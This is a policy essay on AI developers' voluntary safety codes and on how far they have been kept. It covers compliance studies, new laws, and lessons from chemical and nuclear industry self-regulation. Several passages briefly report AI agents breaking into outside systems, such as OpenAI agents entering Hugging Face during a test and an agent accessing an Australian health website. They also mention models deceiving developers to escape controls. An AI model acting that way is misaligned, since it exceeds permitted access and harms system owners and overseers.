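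Confidentiality helps less among AI developers than in aviation. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but six companies know each other's products well, and a description of an incident will often reveal whose model was involved. A neutral body could hold reports until it had several and then publish the common pattern, as MITRE does with flight data. This would suit minor failures that recur at several companies, but it would be too slow for something like the Hugging Face incident, where other organisations might already be under attack without knowing it.

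## The AI industry's codes and how far they have been kept

Members of the Frontier Model Forum promised to warn each other in confidence, so outsiders can do little to check whether they do. Developers have also made public promises, and researchers have compared some of these with what the companies later did. Five codes cover different parts of the cooperation norm.

| Code | Who promised | What they promised | Who checks |
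|---|---|---|---|
| **Partnership on AI (2016)** | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft at first, many others since | Open research and dialogue, and a culture of cooperation | Nobody |
| **OpenAI's Charter (2018)** | OpenAI | To stop competing with a careful rival that is close to success, and help it | OpenAI |
| **White House commitments (2023)** | 16 companies | To test models, share information about risks, protect weights and report publicly | Nobody |
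| **Seoul commitments (2024)** | 16 companies at first, later 20 | To publish a safety framework, and to stop if risks exceed its limits | Each company |
| **White House Accord (2026)** | Six American companies | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that each company hires |

### An early forum and a promise to step aside

The Partnership on AI began in September 2016, four months before the Asilomar meeting. Its founding tenets included striving for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI scientists and engineers, which is nearly the wording of the Asilomar principle. Companies, universities and charities joined to discuss the effects of AI and write guidance together. The tenets didn't say what would count as a breach, and nobody had the power to penalise one.

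The Partnership has produced some useful things, including a public database of AI incidents that it launched in 2020, but it is unclear whether it changed how its members behave. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in October 2020 because it had not found that the Partnership influenced the companies' attitudes. Its departure is only weak evidence that the Partnership had little influence, because Access Now also wanted outright bans on some uses of facial recognition, which a body that included companies selling the technology was unlikely to support. Nobody seems to have published better evidence on either side.

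OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 is far more specific. It commits OpenAI to assisting a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years.

In a race model, a developer that makes this promise sincerely has very low enmity, because it would be content for a careful rival to win. The promise also addresses the most dangerous kind of race, a close finish. But OpenAI alone judges whether the rival is careful enough and close enough to finishing, and whether OpenAI itself is closer. Companies one point apart on an index will seldom agree that one of them is clearly about to finish first. OpenAI appears never to have applied the promise, so there is no record of it being kept or broken.

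In the Charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, while sharing its work on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Since then, it has published less about how it builds its models and has continued to publish some of its safety research.

### What 16 companies promised the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitment closest to the norm was to share information between organisations. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* describes it as covering safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around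 safeguards. Unlike the Asilomar principles, this commitment specifies fairly clearly what a company should share.

However, the commitments were easy to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that they were not binding and covered only future models more powerful than any then available. For the companies that signed in September, the administration changed the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best. This was sensible, because some of those companies might never have built a model that led the field, and the original wording would then have committed them to nothing.

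Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. They counted only material that a company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

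The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

The results for information sharing need some unpacking.

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
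|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| The forum shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 |

Every company met the first indicator by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues weren't convinced that the consortium passed on information about risks, so they gave no further credit for joining it. Without the first indicator, the companies met 18 of the 48 remaining items, or 37.5%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with government, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

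Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but only 17% is consistent with the individual results it reports.) Some of the zeros mean little, because several signatories hardly develop models of their own and have few weights to protect.

The method also makes low scores hard to interpret. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of compliance, and a company that shared every warning privately would get no credit for it. It can be prudent to keep security details private, but Wang and colleagues observe that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

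High scores can be just as misleading. The commitment on watermarking, or marking audio and images so that people can tell a machine made them, had the highest average score, 92%, but many companies met it only because they don't make models that produce audio or images. The scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 items, partly because the promises were so vague. It is hard to say, for example, what would count as breaking a commitment to work on "advancing privacy".

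The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. The Forum's members are also mostly larger companies at the frontier, which have more to report and more staff to report it. A fairer test would look at what each company did before and after it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, though there were few of these because nearly every company signed.

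The Biden administration set up no system for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

### Seoul, and a promise to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents went further. Each promised to publish an account of how it measures the risks of its frontier models, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't reduce enough. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists China's Zhipu AI, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories.

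METR counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks at the end of 2025, when the Seoul commitments had 20 signatories. The commitments did produce some transparency, because outsiders can compare the published frameworks and criticize weak ones.

The second half is much harder to check because each company decides how much risk is too much and can revise that limit later. A company that found its new model over the limit could rewrite its framework and, on a literal reading, still keep the Seoul promise.

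Anthropic's experience is the best test so far of whether a developer can keep a promise to pause despite competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The policy had some effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

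The promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed for an emergency in which someone else was developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. A later version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival had reached the same danger point without equivalent safeguards, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. Every developer in a race can make this marginal-risk argument about the others.

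The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Time*, it would delay development only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic instead promised to report regularly on the risks of its models, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and match or exceed its competitors' efforts on safety.

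Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and a company that had stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also argued that tests often didn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger line, and that no company could achieve the highest level of security against theft without help from governments, which had been slow to act. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

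Critics replied that a promise to stop is valuable because it holds even when stopping is expensive. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, warned in the same *Time* article that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. He thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

In the two-developer game, mutual care is worth 4. If cheating a careful rival yields only 3, one company's unconditional promise to be careful is enough to make the other careful too. If cheating yields 5, the rival hurries anyway and the company that kept its promise gets nothing. In arguing for the change, Anthropic assumes that the industry is in the second situation. Anthropic may be right, but its policy was in force for less than three years, and the company never had to stop for long enough to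 find out how rivals would respond.

Imitation did happen in those years, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks and the Seoul signatories promised to do the same. This is some evidence that rivals respond to a promise when following it requires little sacrifice.

The new promise to match competitors' efforts could work in both versions of the game. If a rival knows that Anthropic will be careful when it is careful and hasty when it is hasty, it gets 4 by being careful and 2 by being hasty, so it should be careful. This requires Anthropic and its rivals to see what each other are doing. The promise to delay when ahead is less useful between rivals, because it gives them no reason to slow down, and a rival that speeds up and closes the gap releases Anthropic from its obligation. It might still prevent a disaster if Anthropic has a large lead, which is when Anthropic loses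 least by stopping.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute adds that all four companies had banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Working with the military isn't necessarily unsafe, but the reversals show how quickly companies revise their own rules when customers and competitors change.

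### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signing followed incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

The Accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for skills in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical threats, and makes sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards, which is the only part that involves rivals working together.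 Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor and no agreed method of testing, so two companies could pass very different audits.

The newsletter AI Central is harsher, noting that the document has 308 words and no penalty for breaking it. It also argues that every frontier developer already had the four layers, and that the companies had publicly demanded much more that month. Dario Amodei had called for embedded evaluators and slower development, yet signed a text that requires neither. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

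AI Central also suspects a commercial motive. The Accord acknowledges that its steps may become law. If they did, the six signatories would have written rules that suit companies with large safety departments, and smaller competitors would have to pay to build their own. This is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the Accord is too weak to matter. Four thin layers of oversight wouldn't be much of a barrier to a competitor that can afford to train a frontier model, though they could be for a small company or a university if a future law didn't exempt it.

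One of AI Central's objections is now out of date. The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it, but it has since acquired some. Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force on AI, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports. The task force started work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the signatories and they agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

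- **By 31 December 2026**, form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring models' alignment and stopping them from entering systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027**, have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance.

The signatories probably differ in how many of the four layers they already had, since the first deadline would have been unnecessary if every company had them all. A shared deadline should at least show which companies lag behind. But the Accord's deadlines don't specify how good the auditors must be, how much they may see or whether they can publish. A company could meet every deadline with an auditor who reads a few documents and reports only to the board. By contrast, the terms of access and publication are at least partly public for the embedded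 assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun.

The Accord's text is also public, which can't be taken for granted. An executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on a separate voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the president to release that framework and objected to a confidential process. Keeping test results secret is easy to justify, but if the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has met them, and rivals have no more reason to trust the developer than before.

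### What the scores measure

Two regularly published indexes track developers over several years. They show trends better than a single study of one code, but neither measures compliance with a particular promise.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. Topics include training data, computing power, a model's abilities and its effects after release.

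| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

The rise in 2024 shows that a public ranking can lead companies to disclose more. The researchers asked developers to submit reports on their own practices, and companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. The later fall is harder to interpret because the researchers revised the indicators and set a higher standard, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. But some companies clearly disclosed less about their newest models. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

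A high score on this index isn't always good news for someone worried about a race. Companies earn points for describing their training data and computing power, which can help a rival catch up, as well as for publishing tests of dangerous behaviour. The index therefore adds together kinds of openness that Bostrom thought had opposite effects. IBM's near-perfect score is good evidence that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business, but IBM gives away less by disclosing because it isn't competing to train the most capable model.

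The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more directly. An independent panel graded nine companies in six areas. The institute openly aims to use the grades to press companies on safety and counter the commercial pressure to cut corners. The panel relies on public material and companies' answers to a survey, but not all companies reply. Five of eight did for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025).

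The grades run from 0 to 4, as in American universities. The top three companies' grades rose slightly in a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. A year later they had 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Between the two most recent editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Because the set of companies changes between editions and the grades are a panel's judgements, small changes such as Anthropic's are not meaningful, and the gap between the leaders and the bottom group is more informative.

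Anthropic's score hardly changed in the year that the company gave up its promise to pause. Improvements elsewhere may have offset this, or the panel may have given the promise little weight. Readers who think such promises are the most important thing a developer can offer can't rely on the overall grade to track them.

OpenAI is the clearest example of why scores shouldn't be treated as measures of safety. It came first in risk assessment in the July 2026 edition, the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The grade wasn't necessarily wrong, since OpenAI may well have had the best testing programme in the industry, and the incident happened partly because it was running demanding cybersecurity tests. But a panel reading published documents couldn't have known about the leaking test environment or the missed warnings.

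Disclosure can still make a company safer indirectly, if outsiders find a weakness in what it publishes and press the company to fix it. Researchers could test this by comparing how often developers with higher and lower scores have serious incidents. But open developers report more of their incidents, so a simple count would make them look worse. Incident reports that the law requires from every developer would allow a fairer comparison.

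### The duties that are now law

Some critics believe that voluntary codes exist to prevent regulation. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, apply this argument to the Asilomar principles, which they see as a way for the people who profit from a technology to decide how society should govern it. They compare the principles with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, where scientists wrote their own safety rules and, in the organisers' view, avoided stringent legislation.

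The Accord looks like a substitute for federal law, at least for now, and Basu describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the incidents. But in Europe and several American states, lawmakers have turned parts of the earlier codes into legal duties. California, for example, now requires large developers to have safety frameworks, which companies first wrote voluntarily.

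| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | A safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed | A public safety framework, and a public report with each new frontier model | A public safety framework |
| **Serious incidents** | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Report within 72 hours |
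| **Outside checks** | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions | None required, but companies must disclose any they use | None required |
| **Status at the end of 2026** | In use, and the AI Office has had powers to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act. Signing the code gives a developer an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused the whole code, but both must still obey the Act and find another way to satisfy the AI Office. This arrangement is stronger than the Seoul commitments, which companies could decline without having to explain themselves to anyone.

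SB 53 covers developers of very large models, with the heaviest duties on those that earn more than $500 million a year. Such a developer must publish a framework and follow it, and California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. The developer still writes the framework itself and can weaken a promise by publishing a new version with its reasons, as Anthropic did in February, but it can't ignore the version in force. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. Outsiders currently know least about these models, and none of the five codes in the first table clearly ensures that public authorities get such summaries.

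New York's law closely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register with the state from November 2026. Illinois also has its own act, so a company that operates nationally has to work with several sets of definitions and deadlines.

These laws require developers to inform the public and the authorities, but not to warn each other. A rival may hear of a problem only if the regulator or the company chooses to pass it on. The agreement between the Forum's members still matters because the law now requires much of the transparency that the norm called for, but very little of the cooperation.

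The definitions also leave gaps. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test and nobody was hurt, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that California's law didn't require a report. Anthropic's three incidents were milder still. A regulator that wanted to hear about such cases would need a lower threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum opposes.

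From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, without naming the companies. Even a summary of very few incidents would be informative, because readers could compare it with what developers disclosed voluntarily in the same period.

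## What makes an industry code hold

The AI industry's codes mostly let each company judge its own compliance, and few have existed long enough to show what happens when complying becomes expensive. Other industries have decades of experience with such codes. The American chemical and nuclear power industries each wrote a safety code after an accident turned the public against them. The nuclear code seems to have worked, while the chemical code failed to reduce pollution, though it may have prevented accidents.

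### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry as well as the company. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls showed that only people living near a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

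The industry's trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

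King and Lenox set out two views of whether such a code can work. Optimists expect companies to improve because they learn from each other, absorb new values and don't want to be embarrassed in front of their peers. Pessimists expect careless companies to join in order to look careful (adverse selection), and members to do less than they promised because nobody checks (moral hazard). In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds free riding, which is tempting because the whole industry shares the harm from one company's failure. A company could also leave the association and still benefit from much of its lobbying, as Jennifer Nash points out in her work on trade associations' environmental codes.

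### What happened to pollution

American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports filed up to 1996 by 3,606 facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

The reports list chemicals that differ widely in toxicity, so King and Lenox weighted each one accordingly. A pound of the most toxic kind counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

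Members polluted more than comparable companies in 1990, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. However, this stricter test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the code didn't help than that it did harm.

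Pollution from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, the code unintentionally sped up improvement among non-members.

King and Lenox conclude that opportunism undermines a code without penalties. Their evidence partly supports this. Members' slow progress fits the idea that companies do less than they promise when nobody punishes them. There is less evidence that the code attracted poor performers. The association imposed it on companies that had already joined for other reasons, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier companies rushed to join later or that cleaner ones left.

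### Later studies of the same code

Companies that join a programme may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might lead the whole company to join, but it wouldn't by itself change what the company's Louisiana plant releases.

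They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants were reducing their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so this equals losing nearly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average change in pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% only in some versions of the analysis. Their method also assumes that companies don't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. But neither the draft nor the later paper found that the code reduced pollution on average.

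For accidents, by contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented about three a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 a year, or roughly 15% of the same starting level. Even the smaller effect would save $180 million a year. In slides on the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they put the industry's yearly accident losses at $3–5 billion, so this would save about 4–6% of the total.

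A likely reason for the difference is that an accident stops production and injures a company's own workers, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. Companies had their own reasons to use what they learned from each other about preventing accidents. If this is right, an AI code without penalties could help with failures that cost the developer money, such as a break-in at its own data centre, but would do less about harm to people who aren't its customers.

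The association tried to fix the code by requiring outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small improvement. Certifiers mainly check that a company has a proper management system, which it can have without reducing its pollution.

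King himself was more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he reports that the association also changed the programme's leadership and created a system for disciplining companies, and that these reforms seemed to be working. Members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also found that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming the public's fears, but those fears had been one of the main pressures on the companies to clean up.

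### Hostages of each other

The nuclear industry's code followed the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, operators misread what was happening, and part of a reactor core melted. A valve had stuck open in much the same way 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the warning hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread such warnings.

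Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, looks at equipment and training, and compares what it finds with the industry's best practice. It then explains its findings to the company's chief executive and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

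Operators can see each other's ratings, but the public can't. At a yearly meeting, chief executives learn how each other's plants have done, and an executive with a bad rating has to face people whose businesses could be ruined by an accident at his plant. Good ratings also save operators money, because the insurance company they jointly own, which requires INPO membership, charges less to insure plants with good ratings.

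INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can fine operators and close plants. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then conducted its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed this support. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its corporate culture needed major changes, and made sure other chief executives knew. The company's chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

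The main argument of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is that after Three Mile Island every operator knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. A careful company therefore had good reason to pay for inspections of careless ones and to accept inspections itself. American law strengthens this common interest. After a serious accident, every operator has to help pay for the damage, whoever caused it, and could now owe more than $150 million per reactor.

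### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. The average reactor produced less than 60% of its maximum possible electricity in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Automatic shutdowns, which often mean something has gone wrong, fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one. Operators have fewer emergencies to handle at a plant that seldom breaks down, although higher output doesn't by itself show that a plant is safe.

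No later accident at an American plant has been as bad as Three Mile Island. This is weaker evidence that reactors became safer than it seems, because such accidents are rare. Only about a tenth of American reactors' operating years came before that accident, so even if reactors had never become safer, there would be about a one in ten chance of the worst accident falling in that period.

The effect of INPO's work is hard to separate from that of other changes. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required new equipment, better training and more inspection. Operators gained experience, and some poorly performing plants closed. About 20 years after the accident, reactors began moving into competitive electricity markets and larger companies began buying them up. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that reactors produced about 10% more after these changes. There is also no comparison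 group, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe in their draft that a code's effect is hard to measure when almost every company adopts it at once.

INPO's inspectors also missed damage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, as did the NRC. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit. It gave operators a way to learn from failures elsewhere, and it could press a chief executive about bad management that broke no particular rule. But the case is evidence for INPO and the NRC together, so nobody can say how well INPO would have done alone.

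Nuclear operators also had an easier problem than AI developers. According to King and Lenox's summary of Rees, there were few operators, and regulation limited competition between them. A utility with a local monopoly lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. The later move to competitive markets partly tested whether limited competition mattered. The economist Catherine Hausman found no sign that the move made plants less safe, which is mildly encouraging for AI. But INPO was about 20 years old by then, and power companies weren't racing to invent a new kind of reactor before their rivals.

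### Why inspection needs penalties

In the Tuck article, King says the most important condition for a successful code is a direct way to punish companies, followed by clear and impartial checks. He adds that companies need a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care's experience suggests that checks do little without penalties, and the two-developer game explains why.

In the version of the game where cheating a careful rival yields 5 and mutual care yields 4, no amount of trust is enough to make care the better choice. If an inspector catches a hasty developer with probability *q* and imposes a penalty of *F*, the average penalty for haste is *qF*. When *qF* is 1.5, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 1/2 chance that its rival will be. When *qF* is 2, care is at least as good as haste whatever the rival does.

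Because the two numbers multiply, a certifier who finds every fault has no effect on this calculation if the company faces no penalty, and neither does a large fine if nobody inspects. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty would have to be 8, twice the value of mutual care, to make trust unnecessary. In a competitive industry with well-hidden research, a code therefore needs either very good access for inspectors or very severe penalties.

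Rivals may struggle to punish each other severely. They are reluctant to do it when they might be next, and antitrust law can restrict what they do. King and Lenox therefore think penalties should come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or the press.

### The standards body that three AI companies are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a similar institution for AI, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body backed by the American government in July 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei published his September essay. OpenAI confirmed the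 work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The fullest account of the plan is Li Jia's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The idea stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, and officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves first. The planned organization, SAFA, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out what companies' voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided who could join or whether it would test models itself.

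The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No major news outlet seems to have reported a launch by early December, so SAFA was probably still a plan.

| | Responsible Care before certification | Nuclear power | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared downside** | Damage to the industry's reputation | Every operator helps pay for a serious accident | Strong after a catastrophe, doubtful after a smaller failure |
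| **Inspection** | Each company assesses itself | Visits by INPO about every two years | Accredited auditors, and perhaps SAFA's own tests |
| **Sanctions** | Expulsion, which the association never used | Bad ratings, higher premiums and pressure from peers | None announced |
| **Regulator in reserve** | None that enforced the code | The NRC | The EU and some states, but no federal AI regulator |
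| **Members** | About a tenth of companies | Every operator | Three founders |

Inspection is the strongest part of the plan for SAFA. If SAFA accredited auditors and gave them a common method, which the White House Accord doesn't do, a pass at one company would mean roughly the same as a pass at another. INPO's use of rivals' staff as inspectors would be hard to copy, because a Google engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn things that are very valuable to Google. Independent evaluators are a sensible substitute, but good ones are scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was on a list of possible scientific advisers to SAFA, although Li notes that the planners hadn't yet approached everyone on it. METR assesses Anthropic and OpenAI, so if she became an adviser, SAFA would need to keep her out of decisions about accrediting METR.

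It is harder to judge whether one AI developer's failure would hurt the others. A catastrophe caused by one model would probably bring strict laws for every developer, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. After a smaller incident, however, a developer's customers can move to a rival, which a nuclear plant's customers usually couldn't do in 1979. Once more AI companies are publicly traded, researchers could use share prices to measure which effect is larger. After Three Mile Island, the shares of other companies with nuclear plants fell. If rivals' shares rise after an AI incident, developers do not yet share the losses from one another's failures.

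Sanctions are the largest gap. The planners' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) and other reports. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business because the law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A private version without government oversight would share FINRA's structure but lack the legal backing that makes brokers obey.

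SAFA might rely on others to penalize developers that fail an audit. Insurers could charge these developers more, and governments and large companies could refuse to buy their models. SAFA could also publish audit results or send the worst ones to a regulator, as INPO did. The founders could agree to these measures before anyone knows whose model will fail first.

A federal AI regulator seems unlikely soon. President Trump strongly opposed AI guardrails in September, and Claims Journal reported that no proposal had much chance of passing Congress before the end of the year. Other governments may provide some of the pressure. On 10 November Australia announced plans for binding rules on frontier developers, including independent evaluation, rapid reporting of incidents and a new regulator with significant penalties (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier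 AI*, 2026). On the same day the government published recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into one of its health websites, and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

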